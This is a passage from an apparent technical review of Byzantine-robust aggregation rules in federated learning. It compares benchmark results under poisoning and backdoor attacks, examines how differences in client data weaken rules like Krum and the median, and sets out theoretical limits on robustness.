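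Blades tests some newer rules, including DnC, which finds the direction in which the updates vary most and discards the updates furthest along it. On CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, DnC was effective against MinMax but not against ALIE, although both attacks hide malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. MinMax usually shifts its updates further, which does more damage if they aren't discarded but makes them easier for DnC to detect.

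SignGuard, another of the newer rules, checks how many of an update's values are positive and how many are negative. It stopped the standard versions of ALIE and MinMax, whose sign counts are unusual. When the researchers changed the attack to invert half of the signs while keeping the proportions normal, the malicious updates got past SignGuard. An attacker who knows the rule could do the same, so SignGuard's rank depends on whether the test includes an adaptive attack.

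### FedSGD swapped for FedAvg

When Li and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with FedAvg, the differences between rules under ALIE nearly disappeared. Every rule scored between 75% and 79%, including ClippedClustering, which had scored 10% with FedSGD. The coordinate-wise median now had the highest worst-case score, rising from chance with FedSGD to 65%, just ahead of ClippedClustering at 63%.

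Sign flipping, by contrast, did more damage with FedAvg than with FedSGD in the Blades tests. With FedSGD on Fashion MNIST, it did little harm to any of the six rules, even when 30% of clients were malicious. With FedAvg, 15% was enough to disrupt four of them, and DnC could not withstand even 5%. The papers that proposed DnC and SignGuard reported robustness to several attacks with up to 20% malicious clients, but their tests used only FedSGD.

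FLPoison allows the same comparison across more attacks. Each number below is a rule's mean accuracy over the eight attacks on updates. The non-IID data come from a Dirichlet split with $\alpha=0.5$, a much milder skew than the $\alpha=0.1$ split that Li and colleagues used. Of the five rules, only FLTrust, listed first, needs a small clean dataset on the server.

| Setting | FLTrust | DnC | Median | Krum | Plain averaging |
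|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FedSGD, IID | 95.4 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| MNIST, FedSGD, non-IID | 88.3 | 66.1 | 52.3 | 45.5 | 47.0 |
| MNIST, FedOpt, IID | 93.3 | 97.6 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 75.1 |
| MNIST, FedOpt, non-IID | 90.8 | 74.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 | 56.5 |
| **MNIST average** | 92.0 | 83.3 | 72.5 | 58.4 | 62.4 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, IID | 75.4 | 75.2 | 71.4 | 65.8 | 57.4 |
| CIFAR-10, FedSGD, non-IID | 69.3 | 52.3 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 51.1 |
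| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, IID | 72.7 | 76.5 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10, FedOpt, non-IID | 70.8 | 75.4 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| **CIFAR-10 average** | 72.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 60.2 | 57.2 |

FLTrust has the highest average on both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues rank it with DnC as the most effective defence against attacks on updates. Yet DnC beats FLTrust in three of the four FedOpt rows, by about four points in each. FLTrust's lead comes from three non-IID rows, where it is ahead by 16 to 22 points. On this evidence, DnC would be the better choice for someone who has IID clients and trains with several local steps, and it would not require clean data on the server.

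Krum's results are similarly uneven. On average, it scores four points lower than plain averaging on MNIST but three points higher on CIFAR-10. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedOpt, it even slightly outperforms FLTrust.

FoolsGold's ranking changes the most. It gives less weight to clients whose updates are too similar to one another, on the theory that attackers act alike. On non-IID MNIST, it averaged 81.1% with FedSGD, second only to FLTrust, but 41.5% with FedOpt, ahead of only one other defence. On CIFAR-10, it failed to run with the settings that Zhang and colleagues used.

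### Clients with different data

Some rules fail even without an attacker. Li and colleagues trained only honest clients on CIFAR-10, using FedSGD and a severe non-IID split ($\alpha=0.1$). Plain averaging reached 81% accuracy, nearly as much as with IID data, while Krum and the coordinate-wise median scored 10% and the geometric median 17%. These three rules pick or approximate a typical client, which works poorly when no client is representative of the whole.

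The trimmed mean also scored 81% in this test, so a comparison without attackers would have ranked it level with plain averaging. But it fell to chance under all six attacks, while plain averaging still scored 79% under the small IPM attack and 68% under label flipping. ClippedClustering had the best average across the attacks but scored only 20% against the large IPM attack, compared with 81% against the same attack on IID data.

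With FedAvg, the rules ranked in a different order on the same split. Without attackers, plain averaging scored 63%, the median 58% and Krum 27%. On non-IID data, the median could therefore score slightly below plain averaging or fail completely, depending on the training algorithm.

In the non-IID tests on MNIST with FedAvg, Krum and the geometric median scored higher under the ALIE attack than with no attack. Krum rose from 73% to 96%, and the geometric median rose from 47% to 96%. Krum probably improved because it normally returns a single client's lopsided update, but here it selected the ALIE vector, which is close to the average of all the honest clients' updates. Both rules scored exactly 96.44% under ALIE, which fits this explanation, and plain averaging scored 96.91%. A high score under attack does not always mean that a rule kept the attackers out.

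Blades adds that ALIE became much more damaging on CIFAR-10 as the split became more uneven. Random noise that clients add to protect their privacy also weakened the rules. On Fashion MNIST with strong noise, all the tested rules fell almost to chance when 10% of clients were malicious. With weak noise, they did about as well as with none.

### From lowered accuracy to backdoors

The rankings in FLPoison change most when the attacker's goal changes. The table shows each rule's mean accuracy under the eight attacks on updates and its mean attack success rate under the seven attacks through data. Those seven are a targeted form of label flipping and six backdoor attacks, some of which also alter the update. A good rule has high accuracy and a low attack success rate.

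| Rule | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 18.8 | 72.0 | 46.3 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 53.2 | 69.8 | 17.6 |
| Norm clipping | 77.9 | 75.6 | 65.4 | 54.5 |
| FLAME | 76.6 | 22.2 | 67.4 | 17.9 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5 | 42.4 | 68.8 | 54.5 |
| Plain averaging | 62.4 | 76.7 | 57.2 | 57.9 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 59.5 | 62.5 | 66.8 | 51.7 |
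| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 69.2 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 9.0 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 32.5 | 64.6 | 8.6 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 27.8 | 63.0 | 11.3 |

On MNIST, the ranking of 17 defences and plain averaging depends on the measure used. Bulyan ranks 17th of 18 by accuracy under untargeted attacks but 3rd by attack success rate, and Krum moves from 15th to 4th. DnC drops from 2nd to 11th, and norm clipping from 3rd to 15th.

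The likely reason is that the two families of attack differ in how far their updates are from the honest ones. ALIE, IPM and MinMax send updates close to the honest ones, which Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan favour. A client that trains on mislabelled images produces a more distant update, which Krum excludes entirely. The median and the trimmed mean work on one parameter at a time, so part of the backdoor can still get through. However, an attacker can get past Krum by keeping the backdoored update within the honest range, as Baruch and colleagues did.

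The rankings also change with the dataset. FLTrust has the lowest attack success rate on MNIST but only the eighth lowest on CIFAR-10. About half of the attacks succeed against DnC on MNIST, compared with 18% on CIFAR-10. Only Krum, its relatives and FLAME do well on both datasets.

A low attack success rate can come at a price in ordinary accuracy. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, the attacks through data succeeded 9.4% of the time under Krum and 38.9% under the geometric median. But Krum's model classified only 44.6% of ordinary images correctly, against 75.8% for the geometric median. Zhang and colleagues combine the two measures into one score,

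$$\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}} + 1 - \text{attack success rate},$$

for which 2 is ideal. With FedOpt, only FLAME and Multi-Krum reached about 1.75. The formula counts the loss of a tenth of the model's original accuracy as equal to ten points of attack success, and someone guarding against a dangerous backdoor might weigh them very differently.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50 clients. Against untargeted attacks, Krum's accuracy fell by about 35%, FLAME's by about 20%, and DnC's and FLTrust's by only about 1%. Against data poisoning, DnC and FLTrust deteriorated the most and FLAME the least. The comparison is slightly unfair to Krum, because its original guarantee covers at most 23 attackers among 50 clients.

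The defences also differ greatly in running time. In an MNIST test, the standard robust rules took roughly 15 to 53 times as long per round as plain averaging, and DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which inspects each client's model in detail, took 1.7 million times as long.

### Repeated and one-round backdoors

The ranking of rules also changes from one backdoor attack to another. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Dao and colleagues, an attacker controlled 10 of 100 clients, and the server drew 10 clients per round. The attack began only after the model had converged. In the repeated version, malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 training images whenever the server selected them, over 300 rounds. In the one-round version, they took part once and scaled up their updates to replace the model.

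The figures are mean attack success rates over the last 30 rounds of the attack period. The attacks in the first two columns use a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger. A3FL, in the third column, is a repeated attack that keeps optimising the patch against the current model.

| Rule | Repeated | One round | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 75.8 | 31.9 |
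| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 49.8 | 98.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 23.3 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 0.0 | 90.0 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 0.0 | 64.5 |

The ranking of Krum and the trimmed mean reverses between the first two columns. Against repeated poisoning, Krum is the best rule and the trimmed mean does worse than no defence. Against the one-round attack, the trimmed mean blocks the backdoor almost completely, while Krum usually fails to block it.

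Dao and colleagues explain that Krum favours the scaled updates because they are close to each other, though far from the honest ones. This can happen only if the round contains many attackers. If there were few, each attacker's nearest neighbours would include some distant honest updates, and Krum would not select it. Krum's failure here therefore probably reflects a round in which attackers made up around half of the clients or more. On handwritten characters, Krum held the one-round attack to a success rate of 0.6%.

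The robust learning rate defence seems to do well in all three columns. It compares the signs of the clients' values for each parameter and reverses the server's step where too few clients agree. But when Dao and colleagues used it to train a model from scratch with no attackers, the model reached only 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% under plain averaging. A model that learns so little is also less likely to learn a backdoor. The late average also hides how well the backdoor worked at its peak. At some point during the repeated attack, it worked on 100% of triggered images under this defence, while under Krum it never exceeded 20.2%. If the first column were ranked by peak success instead of the late average, the robust learning rate would be last.

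No rule in this comparison reliably stopped IBA, an attack that trains a separate network to generate triggers. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 100% of the time under every rule except the robust learning rate, where it succeeded 61% of the time. Part of this success does not depend on the aggregation rule, because optimised triggers exploit weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has. Such triggers fooled the CIFAR-10 model up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had poisoned it.

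Dao and colleagues also attacked two language models, one that predicts the next word in Reddit comments and one that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Under plain averaging, the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time and kept working for at least 200 rounds after the attack ended. The team did not compare defences on these models, so the BackFed rankings apply only to image classifiers.

### The same rule in a different benchmark

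Some of the benchmarks contradict one another. FLAME is one of the strongest backdoor defences in FLPoison, where attacks against it had a success rate of 18% on CIFAR-10. In BackFed, a repeated fixed-patch attack succeeded 84% of the time under FLAME, more often than under plain averaging, and FLAME detected only about one in nine malicious updates. At least two design differences could matter. All clients took part in every FLPoison round, while BackFed sampled a tenth of them each round, and BackFed's attackers waited until the model had converged. Multi-Krum did well in both benchmarks, although in BackFed the server was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round.

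The two benchmarks also give conflicting results for ALIE. Li and colleagues found it harmless on IID MNIST but very damaging on CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, where seven of nine rules scored 26% or less. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the reverse. On IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, ALIE lowered the average accuracy across defences only from 74.7% to 74.4%. On MNIST, averaged over all four settings, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 57.6%. They attribute the weak CIFAR-10 result to the small shift that ALIE's formula produces. But the formula depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers, so it cannot explain why the two groups found different datasets vulnerable. The groups trained different networks, which changes how much honest updates vary. This is a plausible cause, but neither group tested it.

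The two benchmarks that include DnC also give conflicting results for it. In FLPoison, DnC averaged 97.6% on IID MNIST with several local steps, the highest figure in that row. In Blades, also with several local steps, it failed on Fashion MNIST when 5% of clients flipped signs. Part of the difference may come from how sign flipping is defined. Zhang and colleagues define it as reversing the finished update. In Blades, the attacker reverses every local step, which can produce a much larger update. The two definitions are equivalent under FedSGD.

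Small federations leave fewer distinct rules to compare. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) reports 54,214 training runs on real medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. With one attacker, four hospitals are too few to meet the conditions for Krum, Multi-Krum or Bulyan. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the four values and averages the middle two, so it is identical to the median.

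*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a test that also had four clients but included Krum. Two of the five attacks multiplied malicious updates by −10, and Krum was the only one of four rules that kept the model usable under them. With the other rules, prediction error rose to 84, compared with 17 to 26 in the tests where the model remained usable. With $n=4$ and $f=1$, Krum compares each update with just one neighbour and has no guarantee under the 2017 condition, but this single comparison was enough to avoid these two crude attacks.

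Malkani also shows that weighting clients by dataset size can make a robust rule fragile. In a skin-image dataset, one of the six centres held 53.4% of the training images. Under this weighting, that centre alone determines the result of the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, even when every client is honest. When that centre attacked, the attack itself lowered the scores of the weighted versions of these two rules and of centered clipping by 16 to 25 points.

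The unweighted rules also lost accuracy when the largest centre attacked, but mostly because its honest data was missing. For each attacked run, Malkani ran a control without the attacking centre. Losing the centre's honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 points, and the malicious updates lowered it by a further 2.3 to 3.8. On a heart-disease dataset with four hospitals, the lost data lowered accuracy by 15 to 19 points and the attacks by at most 2.6. The other benchmarks do not separate these two effects. When Li and colleagues turned 5 of 20 clients malicious, they also removed a quarter of the honest data, so some of the accuracy loss in their tests would have occurred even with a perfect defence. That share is probably small with IID data, because the remaining clients hold similar examples.

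### Gaps too small to rank

Neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report how much their accuracies vary across repeated runs. Blades reports this spread for one set of tests, on CIFAR-10 under ALIE, which gives some idea of how large a gap must be to be meaningful. The spread is in brackets.

| Rule | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 20% malicious, client momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.05 (0.20) | 73.50 (0.91) | 85.88 (0.22) |
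| ClippedClustering | 85.76 (0.16) | 73.19 (0.98) | 83.06 (0.62) |
| DnC | 85.84 (0.19) | 68.63 (0.40) | 83.60 (0.40) |
| Trimmed mean | 85.98 (0.29) | 66.69 (0.47) | 81.72 (0.44) |
| Coordinate-wise median | 69.38 (0.58) | 27.85 (10.7) | 52.22 (3.73) |

At 10% malicious clients, the first four rules are within 0.3 points of one another, so their order is meaningless, but the median is about 16 points behind them. At 20%, DnC and the trimmed mean fall clearly behind plain averaging, while ClippedClustering remains level with it. Client momentum, the running average of gradients, improves every rule and brings DnC level with ClippedClustering. Server momentum makes every rule worse at this share of attackers, with plain averaging dropping to 60% and ClippedClustering to 42%.

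The spread between runs also grows when a rule is failing. The median's spread was 10.7 points at 20% malicious clients, so a second experiment could easily report 17% or 39%. Differences among rules that have all broken down therefore mean little, and a single run near the breaking point can mislead. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with FedSGD, for example, Li and colleagues recorded 53% accuracy for centered clipping without attackers and 80% under the small IPM attack. That attack only shortens the average step, so either the shorter steps happened to steady the training or the 53% came from an unlucky run.

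By this standard, the main reversals are too large to be noise. ClippedClustering and similarity clustering differ by about 70 points in each direction, and Krum and the trimmed mean differ by 75 or more in the BackFed tests. DnC's four-point advantage over FLTrust in three FedOpt rows is less certain, but probably real. Each of those figures is an average over eight attacks. If each test had a spread of one point and the tests were independent, the difference between two averages would vary by about half a point, or by about 1.3 points if one failing test had a spread of ten. FLTrust's leads of 0.2 and 0.3 points over DnC in the IID FedSGD rows are effectively ties, as is Bulyan's lead over Krum on MNIST attack success, 27.8 against 29.1.

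Results on medical data can be far noisier. For the skin-image dataset, Malkani cites a published baseline of 53.4% for plain averaging without attackers, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points over five runs. With so few runs, a comparison of two rules on such data would reveal only very large differences. Malkani used a simpler, more stable model and ran most settings 20 times.

A ranking can be uninformative even when noise is low, because the rules score about the same under many attacks. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) reports MNIST results for several rules under six attacks, with spreads mostly below one point. Under four of the attacks, all the rules performed about equally well. The geometric median scored 9% under one attack and between 91% and 97% under the other five, so leaving out that one attack would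 have raised its worst case from 9% to 91%. The newly proposed rule had by far the best worst case across all six attacks.

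## Why do differences between clients' data weaken so many rules?

A robust rule can fail on non-IID data even when every client is honest, as Krum and the coordinate-wise median did in Li and colleagues' tests. These rules favor updates that agree with each other, so they discard or override updates from honest clients whose data are unusual. Differences between clients' data also spread honest updates further apart, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

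### Seven clients against three

Suppose ten honest clients train a model with one parameter. Seven send 0 because the model already fits their data. The other three have different data and send 10. The server's rules are set to withstand two attackers, although there are none.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 3.00 |
| Trimmed mean, two cut from each end | 1.67 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=8$ | 1.25 |
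| Norm clipping, $M=2$ | 0.60 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 |
| Geometric median | 0 |
| Krum | 0 |

The trimmed mean drops two of the zeros and two of the tens, so only one of the three unusual clients still counts. Krum gives each client that sent 0 the best possible score, 0, because it has six identical neighbours. A client that sent 10 has only two identical neighbours, so its score is 400.

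With Krum or either median, the model doesn't change, so the next round has the same ten updates and the same result. The model therefore never learns from the three clients. Random noise does less lasting harm, because a client that is an outlier in one round is probably ordinary in the next.

Larger batches don't solve the problem. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of a gradient computed from one example, $B$ the batch size, and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between one client's true gradient and the average over all honest clients. The expected squared distance of an honest update from that average is then

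$$\frac{\sigma^2}{B}+\zeta^2 .$$

A larger batch shrinks only the first term. Client momentum has the same limit.

Clients can end up with a less accurate model when the server rejects their updates. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that an honest client flagged as malicious may also suffer a damaged reputation, be excluded from later training and lose payments.

### Tests with honest clients and copied updates

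Researchers noticed parts of the problem early. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) found in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* that Multi-Krum removed honest clients when their data differed. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* that training with a median can converge to the wrong point. Karimireddy and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the mimic attack, were then the first to describe the problem clearly across several rules, and they traced the failures to the lack of any representative client.

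Their first experiment had no attackers. They removed examples from the MNIST dataset so that each digit had about half as many as the one before. They then sorted the remaining examples by digit and divided them equally among the clients. With 24 clients, about 12 have only the most common digit, 6 have only the next and 3 have only the third. The last 3 clients have all the examples of the other seven digits.

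The mimic experiment used balanced data, with 20 honest clients and about two per digit. Five attackers copied one honest client, so seven clients sent updates for that client's digit. The table gives test accuracies for both experiments.

| Rule | No attack, IID | No attack, non-IID | Mimic, IID | Mimic, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
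| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The no-attack scores of 80% to 90% are worse than they look, because the test set had the same imbalance as the training data. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would score about 87% on this test set, but 30% on one with equal numbers of each digit.

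Centered clipping lost almost nothing in either experiment. It discards no updates, so the rare digits still counted. Karimireddy and colleagues recommended it for practical use, along with averaging updates in small random groups before applying a rule. But they used one fixed formula for the clipping radius and left open how to set the radius automatically.

### How each kind of rule goes wrong

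Krum suffers most because it uses one client's data per round. For the model to learn from everyone, Krum would have to select each honest client about equally often, but it keeps selecting from whichever group is largest or most tightly packed. In *SpectralKrum*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested Krum on CIFAR-10 with a severe Dirichlet split ($\alpha=0.1$). Krum averaged only 26% to 28% accuracy across their attacks, worse than the coordinate-wise median.

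The coordinate-wise median is biased when the clients' values are skewed, with a few lying far out on one side. Label differences produce this pattern. Suppose a simple digit classifier has a weight that links one pixel to the score for the digit 7, and only 7s have ink at that pixel. Before training, the model gives each digit a probability of 0.1. If each of ten clients holds one digit, the client with the 7s sends +0.9 for this weight and the other nine send 0. The mean is 0.09, so the model starts to learn that ink there indicates a 7, but the median is 0, which leaves the weight unchanged.

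Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with three clients whose ideal parameter values are 1, 2 and 10. If each client's error is half the squared distance from its ideal value, the best shared value is the mean, 4.33. Training with the median stops at 2, where the clients' gradients are 1, 0 and −8 and their median is zero. The true gradient at that point, which is their mean, is still −2.33. Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining gradient can be as large as the gap between the median and the mean, however long training lasts.

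One proposed remedy is to add symmetric random noise to each update before taking the median. This brings the expected median closer to the mean, but cutting the bias to a tenth requires noise ten times as large, which increases the variance of the result a hundredfold.

The geometric median has a similar weakness. A client's influence on it doesn't grow with distance, so if seven clients send one update and three send another, the result is the seven clients' update. The trimmed mean has this weakness to a lesser degree because it averages all the values left after removing the highest and lowest, but the removed values can include all of those from a small minority.

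Distance and length thresholds can reject honest clients, because a client may send a long update when the model performs badly on its data. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with a filter that removes the four longest updates each round, when ten clients are honest and four are attackers. The filter rejected 22% to 36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest error, depending on the dataset. Under its worst attack on MNIST, it rejected 92% of them. Some attacks used short updates, so the filter caught no attackers and rejected four honest clients each round.

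These figures probably overstate the problem for ordinary federated learning. To help clients with high error, the experiment used a training method in which each client multiplies its update by its own error, so those clients send longer updates.

A more lenient filter lets through too many malicious updates instead. In the same tests, the defence from *BOBA* (2022) rejected at most 6% of the high-error honest updates but accepted 63% to 86% of the malicious ones.

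Similarity clustering averages only the larger of two groups, so it can discard honest clients whose updates point in a different direction. When clients differ greatly, the direction that DnC uses to find outliers may only separate one honest group from another. In the seven-and-three example, DnC would remove the three clients first because they are furthest from the mean. This could explain DnC's sharp drop on non-IID MNIST with FedSGD in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

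### More room for attackers

To keep honest clients with unusual data, the server has to accept updates further from the average. Attackers can use the same allowance. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* works out the cost for centered clipping. Suppose a fraction $\delta$ of clients are attackers who all send distant vectors in one direction, and the server widens the clipping radius in line with the honest spread. The result $v$ then settles at a distance from the honest mean $\bar{x}$ given by

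$$\lVert v-\bar{x}\rVert^2=\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,S ,$$

where $S$ is the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean. With 20% attackers, the squared error is a third of $S$. If differences in data double the distances between honest clients, the attackers can push the result twice as far. ALIE gains in the same way, because its shift is a multiple of the honest standard deviation.

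Attackers can also place a malicious update in the empty space in the middle of the honest updates. Krum selects it over the honest ones for the same reason it selects ALIE's small shifts.

Karimireddy and colleagues found that when 2 of 20 clients flipped their labels, Krum selected those two attackers almost every time. The attackers had access to all ten digits, while each honest client held only one or two. Even with the wrong labels, the attackers' updates probably lay closer to the middle than any honest update.

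### Accuracy as heterogeneity rises

The truncated-quadratic study varied heterogeneity in steps in its MNIST tests, which used 20 clients, six of them Byzantine. The researchers distributed a share $1-\rho$ of the training data among the clients at random. They sorted the rest by digit and distributed it in order, so a larger $\rho$ means more heterogeneity. The table gives accuracy under two of the six attacks. The IPM updates were seven times as long as the honest mean, while sign-flipped updates were about as long as honest ones.

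| Rule | IPM, ρ = 0.5 | IPM, ρ = 0.6 | IPM, ρ = 0.7 | Sign flip, ρ = 0.5 | Sign flip, ρ = 0.6 | Sign flip, ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 86.8 | 52.8 | 9.2 | 91.1 | 75.7 | 36.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 75.4 | 75.0 | 15.5 | 82.7 | 33.6 | 10.3 |
| Krum | 93.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 50.3 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
| Geometric median | 91.1 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 9.6 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| Truncated quadratic | 96.4 | 96.1 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 94.6 | 93.8 |

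The median's accuracy fell from 87% to chance under IPM as $\rho$ rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Under random noise, it fell only from 94.6% to 92.7% over the same range. The added heterogeneity therefore did little harm unless the attackers could exploit it.

Krum resisted IPM because the long malicious vectors were easy to distinguish from honest updates, but it failed against sign flipping. The geometric median was already at chance under sign flipping at $\rho=0.5$, so this test can't show how much of that failure is due to heterogeneity. Results also varied widely between runs near a rule's breaking point. The standard deviation was 34 points for the median's 52.8% and 40 points for Krum's 50.3%, so some runs probably trained well while others collapsed.

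The new rule keeps updates within a distance $\tau$ of its current estimate and ignores the rest:

$$v \leftarrow v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\lVert x_i-v\rVert\le\tau}(x_i-v).$$

The rule repeats this step several times and sets $\tau$ from the median of the updates and their typical distance from it. Distant attackers have no effect on the result, which explains the high scores under IPM. But the rule doesn't protect a small honest minority. In the seven-and-three example, its estimate moves from 3 to 0.9, then 0.27, and on towards 0. The MNIST tests would not expose this weakness, because even at $\rho=0.7$ the clients shared 30% of the data at random, so every client had some examples of every digit.

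The same study's CIFAR-10 tests show more directly how discarding honest clients lowers accuracy. With $\rho=0.4$ and only 2 of 25 clients sending noise, the geometric median reached 72% accuracy and Krum 53%. Krum excludes noise easily, so most of the gap probably comes from the honest updates it left out. Under ALIE, Krum's accuracy rose to 69%, probably because the malicious vector was close to the honest average, as in Li and colleagues' MNIST tests.

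### Different labels, inputs and dataset sizes

Clients' data can differ in several ways. Label skew means that clients hold different proportions of the classes, as when one has mostly handwritten 7s and another mostly 3s. Feature skew means that the same class looks different from client to client, as handwriting does from person to person. Clients may also have very different amounts of data.

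Nearly all of the evidence above concerns label skew. Karimireddy and colleagues and the truncated-quadratic study sorted data by label and gave clients equal amounts. Dirichlet splits skew the labels too, but they usually also make dataset sizes unequal. With 20 clients, ten equally common classes and $\alpha=0.1$, the standard deviation of dataset size is about 80% of the average. Results on such splits, including those of Li and colleagues, therefore mix the effects of label skew and unequal dataset sizes.

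Feature skew has received less attention than label skew. *ProDiGy* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) separates the two, using a Dirichlet split of CIFAR-10 for label skew and FEMNIST's different writers for feature skew. Any lasting difference between honest clients' gradients adds to $\zeta^2$, so feature skew should harm the same rules. How much it harms them in practice is less clear, because although Malkani's medical datasets come from real hospitals, their clients may differ in patients, equipment and size all at once.

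Unequal dataset sizes are a separate problem because smaller datasets give noisier updates. The typical error of an honest gradient shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a client with 25 examples has about ten times the error of a client with 2,500. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) concludes that a distant update from a client with little data is not evidence of malice.

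Giving more weight to larger datasets helps when every client is honest. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2022) compared rules without an attack on three datasets split very unequally among clients. Rules that ignored dataset size, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, consistently scored below rules that used it. The unweighted mean also scored lower, even though it discards no updates, so discarding updates can't fully explain the gap.

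But the server usually has to rely on each client to report how much data it holds. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that an attacker can claim a huge dataset to give its update more weight. The server can prevent this by ignoring dataset size, but it then loses some accuracy.

### When differences between honest clients help

FoolsGold, a defence proposed by Fung and colleagues, uses similarity between clients' updates to detect sybils, which are fake clients run by one attacker. In their MNIST example of such an attack, ten honest clients each held images of a different digit. Two sybils that labelled 1s as 7s outnumbered the only honest client with 1s, and the final model classified 96% of 1s as 7s.

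FoolsGold compares the directions of the clients' updates, by default summed over all rounds so far. Let $c_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between clients $i$ and $j$. Each client starts with the weight

$$a_i=1-\max_{j\ne i}c_{ij},$$

so a client that closely resembles any other gets almost none. Before this step, FoolsGold reduces a client's similarity to any client that has an even closer match elsewhere, which protects honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil. It then divides all the weights by the largest one, replaces each with $\ln\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}+0.5$, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1.

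FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are similar, works well when honest clients have different data. If the closest pair of honest clients has a similarity of 0.1 and two sybils have a similarity of 0.95, the sybils get a weight of 0. The honest clients keep weights at or near 1, including any with unusual data that Krum would ignore. Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 sybils on ten honest clients, which no rule that needs an honest majority could do.

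The result can reverse when honest clients are alike and there is only one attacker. Suppose honest updates have a similarity of 0.83 to one another, and the attacker's update has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Each honest client starts with a weight of 0.17, and the attacker starts with 0.95. After rescaling and the final step, every honest client has weight 0 and the attacker has weight 1.

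*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) may describe a real case, from tests on models that classify graphs. With a single malicious client, FoolsGold failed to stop the backdoor, and the model also failed at its ordinary task. The paper's hypothesis is that FoolsGold gave the malicious client a high weight and the honest clients low ones.

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold with similar honest clients. They varied the clients' data from separate classes to fully shared ones, and the attack never succeeded more than 1% of the time. But those tests always included five sybils, which remained more alike than the honest clients. In their other tests, FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, and in one case it wrongly penalised an honest client for resembling the attacker. They recommended combining FoolsGold with a defence such as Multi-Krum.

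Local training steps make honest updates more alike, which could also weaken FoolsGold. This may be why FoolsGold did much worse with FedOpt than with FedSGD on non-IID MNIST in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

ProDiGy multiplies each client's score for being close to the wider group by its score for differing from its nearest neighbours, and gives no weight to the $f$ clients with the lowest products. Clients that send near-identical updates therefore lose weight, as they do under FoolsGold. But the rule can still exclude honest clients with unusual data, because a client far from everyone else gets a low score for closeness.

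## How much damage can no rule prevent?

Suppose the server again receives the updates 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.4 and −29. If the fifth client is malicious, the right result is 1.0, the mean of the other four. If the fifth client is honest but has very unusual data, the right result is −5, the mean of all five. The server has the same five numbers in both cases, so any formula it applies to them gives the same answer. An answer of 1.0 or −5 could be off by 6. The safest answer is −2, which is off by 3 either way. Researchers have used this kind of ambiguity to derive limits that hold for every possible rule.

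### Why no rule dominates

A rule's error on a list of updates is the distance between its output and the mean of the honest updates. Plain averaging has zero error when all clients are honest, and a dominant rule must do at least as well. But any list of vectors could have come from honest clients, so a dominant rule would have to return the mean of every list. That would make it plain averaging, which a single malicious client can steer anywhere. So no rule that uses only the updates can dominate.

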